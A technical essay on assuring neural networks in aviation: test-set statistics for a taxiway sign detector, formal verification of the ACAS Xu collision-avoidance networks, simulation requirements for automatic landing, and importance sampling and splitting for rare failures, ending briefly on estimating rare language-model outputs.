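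Without independence, we can infer very little about missed signs from the average miss rate per image. At a miss rate of 10%, an average encounter has 1.2 misses and a failed encounter has at least seven, so the share of encounters that fail could be anywhere from zero to 1.2/7, or about 17%. To guarantee the objective from the average alone, the network would need a miss rate of about 1 in 8,600 per image, roughly a thousandth of the rate allowed if misses are independent.

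A high miss rate can also be harmless. A network that recognised signs only in the nearer half of each approach would miss six of the twelve images every time, a miss rate of 50%, but the system would still confirm every sign.

Engineers can still use the 10% figure as a design aim, to judge whether a network is roughly good enough before anyone has built the rest of the system. The evidence for the objective has to come from whole encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, 15,000 encounters without a missed sign would support 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, however strongly the images within each encounter depend on one another. That would take 7,500 flights, although testers could collect the recordings faster by seeking out signs. The detector in the table would very probably fail within the first 300 encounters. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would have only a 47% chance of completing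 the test without a miss.

Measuring the average more precisely wouldn't solve the problem. If ordinary encounters fail at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, only about one in 6,700 encounters (1.5 × 10⁻⁴) may be hopeless. Encounters that rare would change the average miss rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Testers are more likely to find them by examining the errors themselves, as in step 8 of EASA's route.

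In *MLEAP*, the 2024 report of a research project for EASA on approving machine learning, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues raise the same concern about accuracy figures in general. They ask what an accuracy of 95% means for a system, and where the other 5% of outcomes fall. One of their test cases is a model that looks for damage on aircraft in service, with a target of 95%. If the missed 5% were scattered at random, a second inspection might find most of them, but it might find none if they were all dents of one kind.

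### How many test images

A network that misses 10% of its test images won't have a true miss rate of exactly 10%. Pai limits the difference with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to an average of independent results between fixed limits, here 0 for a detection and 1 for a miss:

$$\Pr(|\text{true rate} - \text{measured rate}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\eta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here *η* is the number of test images and *ε* is the tolerance, the largest difference that the developers will accept. The inequality holds whatever the distribution of the inputs, as long as the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service. If the developers accept a probability *δ* of a larger difference, they need

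$$\eta \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Pai sets the tolerance at 0.012, half the difference between the measured limit of 10% and the true limit of 12.4%. He chooses a *δ* of 10⁻³ based on the size of the safety objective. The two don't need to match, because *δ* measures doubt about the evidence and the objective limits failures in service, but 99.9% confidence is reasonable. The formula then gives 26,393 images. If the network missed exactly 10% of them, the developers could be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate was no more than 11.2%. Assuming independence, that rate corresponds to about 10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter, half the objective.

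The test images must be independent, so the testers can count only one from each encounter and need 26,393 encounters. Testing the objective directly at the same 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 encounters without a missed sign. The image test needs only slightly fewer, and its result still depends on the false assumption about misses within an encounter. Its main advantage over the direct test is that it allows some errors.

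Hoeffding's inequality also gives a larger sample than necessary here, because it allows for results as variable as coin tosses, and misses at a rate of 10% vary less. Pai notes that a normal approximation could give smaller samples if its assumptions hold. For the same tolerance and confidence, the approximation gives roughly 7,000 images.

For very small error rates the waste becomes absurd. To measure a rate to within 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the inequality requires

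$$\eta \ge \frac{\ln 200}{2 \times 10^{-18}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{18}$$

A test without failures needs about 4.6 billion independent trials to support a limit of 10⁻⁹, while Hoeffding's inequality needs nearly 600 million times as many at the same confidence. The gap is this large because the number of samples in Hoeffding's formula grows with the square of 1/*ε*, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images. In a test without failures, a limit ten times lower takes only ten times as many trials. Developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to check a miss rate of around 10%, but it requires far too many samples to provide direct evidence for the strictest aircraft limits.

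### Bounds based on model complexity

Developers could save a lot of testing if they could bound the gap from the training data alone. They can't simply put the number of training images into the formula above, because it applies to a model fixed before they look at the data, and training selects a model because it fits the data. Pai suggests using the formula to size both training and test sets. He mentions the union bound, the standard correction for selection, but his version of the formula covers only one fixed model.

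If the developers choose among *K* candidate models, each model has a small chance of looking better on the data than it really is. Adding up these chances replaces ln(2/*δ*) with ln(2*K*/*δ*). The table applies this correction to the same tolerance of 0.012 and confidence of 99.9%.

| Candidate models | Independent images needed |
|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 26,393 |
| 100, fixed in advance and compared on the same images | about 42,000 |
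| Every network that 10,000 bits can describe | about 24 million |
| Every network with a million 32-bit parameters | about 77 billion |

The second row shows that developers can compare a moderate number of finished models on one test set with a modest statistical penalty, which they must account for. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that developers must carefully control such comparisons to avoid invalidating the guarantees. A team that keeps adjusting its network after seeing the test results is in effect training on the test set, and correcting for the number of models it tried would no longer be enough to preserve the guarantee. EASA notes that if developers improve the data or training after a poor test, they may need to collect a new, independent test set.

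The deep network in the last row has a million parameters, which is small by current standards, yet the bound requires more sign images than anyone could collect. This is because the bound has to hold for every network that the parameters can represent, including those that memorise the training images and do no better than chance on other images. Training may well avoid such networks in practice, but this kind of bound does not account for that.

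EASA's own example uses a more general measure of complexity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that some model in a family could label correctly whichever labels they had. For a family with VC dimension *d* and *N* training examples, the bound is

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

With a VC dimension of one million and a million training images, the bound is 0.83. This bound allows for a network that made no errors in training to be wrong 83% of the time in service. A hundred million images would lower the bound to 0.23, which is still far above the sign detector's margin of 0.024.

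EASA began to study these bounds with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on neural networks. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing system as its example. EASA concluded from this project that the bounds for large models are often too large unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. It didn't rule out sharper bounds in the foreseeable future. Meanwhile, it pointed applicants to bounds from the test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set as well as the training data.

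The two organisations' second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, covered the later stages of development. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when a network moves from the development computer to the aircraft's hardware. Engineers often simplify the network for this move, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which can change its answers. A bound proved for the original network therefore doesn't automatically apply to the one on board, so EASA asks applicants to measure the final version on the test set too and to feed the result back into the safety assessment. The guarantees also hold only if inputs in service follow the distribution that the developers assumed, so they lapse if the camera is used in conditions outside the ODD.

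EASA expected the MLEAP project to refine its guidance on generalisation. Galibert and colleagues tried several generalisation bounds on small test problems and then on three aviation uses: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and advising drones on avoiding collisions. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise enough to add confidence that performance on the test data would hold on new data, but for deep networks they were inconclusive. The results also varied with the network's architecture, so a conclusion from one method didn't carry over to others.

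Some measures of complexity that are easier to compute can be misleading. Galibert and colleagues point out that certain norm-based measures, which summarise the size of a network's parameters, correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used one of these to choose between two networks might pick the one that generalises worse.

These findings are a reason to use a smaller network where one can do the job. Developers could also compress the network, which EASA mentions as a way to obtain stronger bounds. In the table, describing the network in 10,000 bits instead of 32 million cuts the number of images needed from 77 billion to 24 million. The developers must fix the method of description before training, and they would have to install the compressed network because the bound covers only that one. The compressed network might not detect signs well enough after losing more than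 99.9% of its description. Even if it did, 24 million independent images is about 900 times the size of the test set that Pai derives for a single fixed network.

A separate test set is more practical for the sign detector, which uses a deep network. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing bounds with other evidence, including statistical tests, simulation of different scenarios and error analysis. Error analysis is particularly important because both kinds of bound limit only the average miss rate. A sharper bound would reduce the number of images the developers need, but a network that misses almost every sign in low sun on a wet surface could still meet it.

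## Mathematical proof over a bounded set of inputs

Formal verification can rule out the clusters of errors that an average error rate may hide. Engineers choose a region *R* of inputs and a property *P* that the network's output should have there, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$\text{for every } x \in R:\quad P(f(x)) \text{ is true}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the network's output for input *x*. The region can contain infinitely many inputs, and the proof covers all of them. The claim contains no probability, so it doesn't depend on an operational profile. It needs no list of failure modes either, because it excludes every violation of the property, whatever went wrong in training. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates it.

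### How a verifier covers every input

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check exactly.

For example, a small network might have one input *x* and two neurons, max(0, *x*) and max(0, 1 − *x*), and output their sum. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 2 when *x* lies between −1 and 2.

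| First neuron | Second neuron | Where this happens | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | *x* from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | *x* from 1 to 2 | *x* | 2 |
| Off | On | *x* from −1 to 0 | 1 − *x* | 2 |
| Off | Off | Nowhere | | |

These four cases prove the property. If the limit were 1.5, the second row would supply a counterexample, *x* = 2.

The number of cases doubles with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. A practical verifier has to avoid checking most of the cases.

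### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

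Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

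The Reluplex solver works roughly as follows:

1. It writes the network as a set of equations, and adds the limits of the region and the opposite of the property. Any solution is then a counterexample.
2. It looks for a solution with the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, and lets neurons temporarily break the on/off rule.
3. It repairs these neurons one at a time. Only if a neuron has needed five repairs does the solver split the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off.
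4. As it goes, it narrows the range of values that each neuron can take. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, this often settles all the others.
5. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

One property requires that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. The solver proved this for all 42 networks tested, taking about 11 minutes per network on average.

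| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder close, ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours, without the 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
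| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |

The researchers decided that the 35 counterexamples in the third row were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. In this case, the error was in the property being checked. The counterexample in the fourth row was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the developers intended to correct it by retraining.

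### Larger networks and smaller regions

Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that included the ACAS Xu networks. The top three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. They had at most 116 seconds for each combination, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed only about two. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

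The gain comes partly from graphics processors and partly from a method that suits them. The best tools first calculate limits on every neuron's output for the whole region at once. In the tiny network above, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, so the sum is at most 4, which is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 2. The verifier then divides the region and repeats the calculation on each piece. If it cuts the range of *x* at 0 and at 1, it gets a limit of 2 in each of the three pieces, which completes the proof. A graphics processor can work on many pieces at the same time.

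The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2026 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 properties set for that network. The properties concerned small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel.

This result bears on an objection from Levy and Perl (2026), who write in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact proof is intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since the difficulty depends on the region of inputs as well as the network. But a proof about small changes to one image is much weaker than a proof about a whole class of encounters between aircraft. Levy and Perl also prefer statistical estimates of robustness because a verifier needs access to the network's parameters, which sellers of commercial models may refuse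 to share. This matters less for an aircraft manufacturer that trains its own network.

### From one answer to a whole encounter

The head-on property in the first row of the table does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision. In that region the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. In that time, even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. Unless the aircraft are at different heights, the advice comes far too late. The proof does not show whether the networks gave good advice earlier, when a turn could still have helped.

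To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to account for how the aircraft move. The network's advice changes the aircraft's position, and the new position becomes the network's next input, forming a closed loop. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the aim as showing that the system cannot reach any unsafe state within a given time.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop for the same 45 networks by working backwards from a collision:

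1. They divided all the unsafe states, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, into small cells.
2. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the advice would really have led to the cell.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, or until they reached the start of an encounter, with the aircraft about ten nautical miles apart.

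To make the number of network runs finite, they rounded the positions, headings and speeds before each run. They also assumed, in the system's favour, that its sensors were perfect, that the drone followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

Both the original networks and the version with rounded inputs still allowed collisions. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded version safe only when they put stricter limits on the drone's own speed. The finding of collisions is the stronger result, because a system that fails under ideal conditions can't be safe over a domain that includes those conditions. The safety result would still have to hold with sensor errors and intruders that turn.

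Closed-loop proofs can succeed for a whole system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports such proofs for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

### When the inputs are pictures

Engineers can describe an ACAS Xu encounter as ranges of distances, angles and speeds. They can also compare the networks with the lookup table, which gives the intended advice for every state it contains. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the two open-source systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They ran networks on every point of the tables and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. This check isn't a proof over the whole region, because it leaves out the inputs between the points. An earlier study they describe used verifiers to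 cover those inputs too, in 304,000 continuous boxes, but only for fixed aircraft speeds.

The sign detector has no table of right answers, and nobody can write down the region its developers want, which is every picture of a "No Entry" sign that the camera could take. A rule in terms of pixel values that picked out exactly those pictures would itself be a perfect sign detector, making the network unnecessary.

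Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, that no small change to a known picture alters the answer. One group of problems in the 2026 contest uses networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and were specially trained to make proofs easier. One of them classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct even if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For the rest of the correctly classified images, it either found a changed image that the network got wrong or ran out of time. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classified only 57% of the images correctly, with proofs for 35%.

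Each of these proofs covers around 10²¹⁴⁷ images, more than any amount of testing could, but to a person those images all look almost identical. A picture of the same sign from a metre further on lies outside the region, as does one with glare on it. The 66% is also an average over a sample of images, so developers who want to apply it to new images still need independent samples from the operational profile.

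The contest's traffic-sign problems gave worse results. Two of the three networks recognised more than 95% of the German road signs in their test set. No tool proved that any of them would withstand small changes to a picture, and the winner found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases.

A model of the camera lets engineers define the region in physical terms instead. In one set of problems, the camera moved or turned slightly in a modelled room, and the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties. The movements were about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers in less than a millionth of a second.

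Another set covers a more useful range of inputs. Researchers trained a second network to generate the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. They joined this generator to the network that steers the aircraft, so the combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools settled all 60 properties, which concern whether the steering stays close to a simpler model. This is a promising way to define a region of inputs, but the proofs apply only to pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't cover low sun on a wet surface, for example, if it never learned to produce that condition.

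### Whether the proof fits the installed system

Most verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their solver used rounded arithmetic and couldn't guarantee correct results. The network on the aircraft also rounds, often differently from the copy engineers verified. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the network chooses. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring a margin between the right advisory's score and the others, and some verifiers now allow for rounding in their calculations. If the network has only a few inputs, engineers could also round those inputs, as Bak and Tran did, and run the installed program on every combination of the rounded values.

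The verifier may contain errors. In the main part of the 2026 contest, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner gave only one such answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of a group of image networks, while the winner reported 123. ACT received full marks because no other tool produced a valid counterexample, but some of its proofs could still be unsound.

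Some of the contest's problems have known answers or hidden counterexamples, which help expose faulty tools. A better safeguard would be for the verifier to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the contest.

### What a proof adds to a failure probability

A proof divides Pai's sum over inputs into two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in R} \Pr(x)\,\mathbf{1}_f(x) \;+\; \sum_{x \notin R} \Pr(x)\,\mathbf{1}_f(x)$$

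If the property excludes every kind of failure in *R*, the first part is zero. The head-on property wouldn't exclude them all, because a network could satisfy it and still advise a turn in the wrong direction.

Other evidence has to cover the demands outside the proved region. Suppose that a proof covers 99% of the demands on a system, and that testers draw 3,000 demands from the remaining 1% and see no failures. This supports a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ outside the region at 95% confidence, and therefore at most 10⁻⁵ overall. Without the proof, the same claim would take 300,000 demands without a failure. The 99% figure depends on an operational profile, although the proof does not. A proof could support a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand with no other evidence only if at most one demand in a billion fell outside the region.

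Proofs about small changes to stored pictures remove almost nothing from the sum, because a new picture is hardly ever within two steps of a stored one in every colour value.

The argument from perfection fails for a network with known errors, but a proof that covers a substantial region *R* can make the argument usable there, because a network that makes mistakes elsewhere can still be perfect within *R*. The assessor's confidence in this has to reflect any doubts about the verifier, the property and the installed version. If the assessor is 99.9% sure and the system then handles 10,000 demands from *R* without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability in *R* is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per demand. This figure is proportional to the assessor's doubt, so at 99% confidence it is ten times as high.

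## Simulation and the estimation of rare failures

A simulator can test a system far more times than real operation can, and authorities already rely on simulation to approve automatic landing systems. These systems can land an airliner in thick fog by following radio beams from the ground or corrected satellite signals. Manufacturers could not fly enough real landings to show how rarely such a system misses the runway, so they simulate most of them.

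### Automatic landing

In Europe, EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) limits how often a landing may end badly even though nothing has broken. The limits apply per landing:

| Event | Limit when all variables vary as expected | Limit when one variable is at its worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 feet beyond the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 2,700 feet) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 3,000 feet) |
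| Outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load on the structure above its limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The American criteria are in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026), which took over from an older circular, AC 120-28D, in May. They contain the same average limits. A manufacturer can show that it meets them roughly as follows:

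1. It draws a landing weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, approach speed and airport from the distributions it expects in service.
2. It draws a wind from a published model, which gives the probability of each wind speed and direction and adds turbulence.
3. It draws errors in the guidance signal and small deviations in the aircraft's own equipment.
4. A computer calculates the aircraft's path to the runway, usually faster than real time, and records where and how hard it lands.
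5. The manufacturer repeats this many times and counts the landings outside each limit.
6. It then fixes one variable at its worst value, lets the others vary as before, and repeats the exercise.

The last step identifies dangers that an average would not show. Suppose that 1% of landings have an extreme centre of gravity, and that 5 in 100,000 of those end too far along the runway. These landings add only 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the average probability, so the aircraft could meet the first limit. With the centre of gravity fixed at that extreme, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the second limit. For wind, EASA instead adjusts the average limit by the probability of the reported wind.

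A similar check would help with the sign detector, which fails mostly when the sun is low and the surface is wet. Suppose the sun is low in 1% of operating hours and the surface is wet in a tenth of those. Fixing the sun at its lowest then gives about 10⁻³ failures per hour, more than 80 times the average over the whole domain, which a tester would notice. But varying one condition at a time can miss a failure that requires three or four unusual conditions together.

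The FAA instead applies its looser limits to satellite guidance with an undetected fault, and the manufacturer may not multiply the result by the probability of the fault. The manufacturer also may not take credit for pilots using automatic landing only occasionally. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) also forbid this credit, because automatic landing must be at least as safe as manual landing.

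EASA lets the manufacturer use the looser limits for a particular airport, since the runway's slope and altitude are then known. Passengers on an airline based there could therefore face up to ten times the average risk. The airline still needs its own operational approval.

### Checking the simulator

Manufacturers typically fly about 100 real landings. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 landings within the limits support a probability of at most 3% for each kind of bad landing, which is 30,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁶. Manufacturers therefore use the flights to check the simulator, because so few landings can't establish the probability directly.

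Instruments on the test aircraft record its path, its rate of descent, the wind and the touchdown point. Engineers compare individual flights with simulations of the same conditions, and the spread of real touchdown points with the simulated spread. The flights should include the strongest steady winds that the simulation uses, typically at least a 25-knot headwind, a 15-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind. If those winds don't occur during the test programme, both agencies can accept at least four landings in winds of 80% of the limit or higher. EASA sets further conditions, such as evidence that the system still has control to spare at the full limit.

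For high airports, the agencies restrict how far the simulation may extrapolate. These are EASA's values:

| Altitude of the test flights | Highest airport that simulation can then support |
|---|---|
| Sea level | 5,500 feet |
| 3,000 feet | 7,000 feet |
| 5,000 feet | 8,000 feet |
| 9,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
| 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet |

The permitted gap falls to zero at 11,000 feet. EASA warns in *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022) that a demonstration with one kind of landing guidance may also not hold for another, because their errors differ.

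Comparing a simulator with 100 real flights might reveal that a common outcome is ten percentage points more frequent in reality, but it can't reveal a difference of one in a million. Confidence in the rare cases has to come from the physics. Engineers know the equations of motion well, and the same equations apply in strong and light winds. The FAA therefore reviews the equations and their data in each case, including the landing gear model and the change in lift close to the ground.

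Systems that guide a human pilot to the runway through a head-up display are harder to simulate, because a person has to fly every landing. The FAA requires the same touchdown performance from them but typically expects only about 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones. Counting failures in 1,100 landings cannot show a probability as low as 10⁻⁶, so the claim has to depend partly on extrapolation from the spread of the results.

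Such extrapolation can be badly wrong. Suppose an aircraft's outer wheels are 20 feet from its middle, so it exceeds the sideways limit if its middle is more than 50 feet from the centreline. In 99% of landings, its position follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 feet. In the other 1%, which are gusty, the standard deviation is 20 feet. The overall standard deviation is 10.1 feet, and fitting one normal distribution to all the landings would give a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ of exceeding the sideways limit, which is within the permitted probability. The true probability is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 150 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the gusty landings.

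A simulator for the sign detector is a harder case than either, because it has to produce pictures. No established equation predicts how a network will respond to glare, and a network may read every artificial picture of a wet taxiway correctly but fail on real ones. Testers could photograph real signs in known conditions, recreate the same scenes in the simulator and compare the network's outputs for each pair. Similar average accuracy on both sets would be weak evidence that the simulator is realistic, because the network might fail on different scenes in each.

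### How many runs plain sampling needs

Even a perfect simulator leaves the problem of counting very rare failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, testers estimate *p* by the share of *n* independent runs that fail. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Since *np* is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. The last column is based on an assumed run time of a tenth of a second.

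| Failure probability | Runs needed for 10% relative error | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 116 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 317 years |

A thousand processors could finish the runs in the last row in about four months, so plain sampling at 10⁻⁹ takes a lot of computing but is possible with a fast simulator. A camera simulator that runs in real time, with each approach to a sign lasting five and a half seconds, would take more than 17,000 years to complete 10¹¹ runs on one machine.

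### Importance sampling

Testers can save most of these runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, and then correcting for it. The method is called importance sampling:

1. Choose a proposal *q*, an artificial profile in which the dangerous conditions are common.
2. Draw runs from *q* instead of the operational profile.
3. Give each run a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability under *q*.
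4. Add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs.

In the notation used for Pai's sum over inputs, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}_f(x_i)$$

For example, suppose low sun on a wet surface accounts for 0.1% of encounters with a sign, and the system misses 1% of signs in those conditions and almost none elsewhere. The true failure probability is then 10⁻⁵ per sign. Testers run 20,000 simulated encounters, half of them in low sun on a wet surface. Each encounter in that half has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the system misses 100 of those 10,000 signs and none of the others, the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need ten million encounters for the same precision, 500 times as many.

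The 10% is misleading, though, because it reflects only the kind of failure the testers saw. Ten thousand ordinary encounters without a miss support an upper bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate in ordinary conditions, 30 times the estimate. The testers need some other reason to believe that ordinary encounters are nearly free of failures.

The error is worse if the proposal leaves out a dangerous condition. Suppose snow half hides one sign in 10,000 and the system always misses those signs. The true failure probability is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the proposal never generates snow, the estimate stays at 10⁻⁵, one-eleventh of the true value, and more runs make it look more precise without correcting the error.

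Giving snow a tiny share of the proposal makes the method correct on average but hardly helps in practice. If snow appears in one simulated encounter per million, 98% of tests with 20,000 encounters will contain none and give the same low estimate. The other 2% will usually contain one, with a weight of 100, and the estimate will jump to about 5 × 10⁻³, far above the true value. Such a jump would alert testers to the problem, but most testers would never see one.

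A common precaution is to draw half of the runs from the real operational profile. No weight can then exceed 2, and 10,000 runs drawn from that profile would have a 63% chance of including at least one snow-covered sign. This protects somewhat against overlooked conditions that occur about once in 10,000 encounters, but almost not at all against conditions that occur once in a billion.

### Multilevel splitting

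Some failures develop gradually, as when gusts push a landing aircraft further and further from the centreline. Multilevel splitting uses this to break one very rare event into several less rare ones. A test of the sideways limit might go like this:

1. Choose six increasing distances from the centreline, the last of which counts as a failure.
2. Simulate 1,000 approaches. Suppose 100 of them reach the first distance.
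3. Save the state of the aircraft and its controls at the moment each of the 100 got there.
4. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with new random gusts. Suppose 100 of these reach the second distance.
5. Continue until the runs reach the last distance, and multiply the shares that succeeded at each stage.

If a tenth of the runs succeed at each stage, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶, after 6,000 partial runs. If the stages were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need nearly 19 million runs for that precision. The real error is larger because many later runs start from copies of the same few states, but the method still needs far fewer runs than plain sampling. Three more stages would reach 10⁻⁹ with 9,000 runs in total.

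Splitting needs a good measure of progress towards failure. If a sudden guidance fault can throw the aircraft off course in the last second, the warning distances do not predict it. Splitting would then concentrate its runs on aircraft that drift slowly and would probably miss the sudden failures.

Splitting also can't change a condition that was fixed at the start. For the sign detector, the testers could define the stages by the number of images missed so far. But if only one encounter in a thousand has low sun on a wet surface, 1,000 starting runs have a 37% chance of including none, and copying those runs can't produce one. Testers would have to combine splitting with importance sampling of the starting conditions, or use subset simulation, a version of splitting that also changes the starting conditions from stage to stage. Researchers have applied subset simulation to a detailed model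 of automatic landing.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

An engineer who wants to improve a design may only need examples of failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed a method of searching for them in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). A learning program controls the random parts of a simulation, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres. It is rewarded for bringing the aircraft into a near collision and penalised for improbable events. Over many attempts, it learns to find failures that are relatively likely to happen.

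The result is a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood, but these likelihoods don't add up to the system's failure probability. A scenario with a probability of 10⁻¹² might be the only one of its kind, or one of a million similar scenarios that together have a probability of 10⁻⁶. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, because it may have missed the scenarios in which the system fails. Testers can still use the list for estimation by building an importance sampling proposal around the failures it contains.

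Feng and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated cars around an automated vehicle to drive normally most of the time but make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments. Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary driving that a learning program learns almost nothing from it, so they removed the uneventful states from the training data and connected the critical ones. They then weighted the simulated crashes to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

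They tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At the top of that range, a test would need about 10⁶ runs instead of 10¹¹. The estimated crash rate still depends on the model of normal driving, however. If real drivers sometimes do things that the model gives zero probability, the weights can't account for the crashes that result.

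### Rare outputs of language models

Testers of language models face a similar counting problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied small models with one to four layers. They asked how often a model would rank one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely continuation of a text drawn at random from a chosen distribution.

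Researchers compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare token. In importance sampling, a program searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. In extrapolation, the researchers fit a distribution to numbers inside the model and use its tail to estimate the token's probability. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

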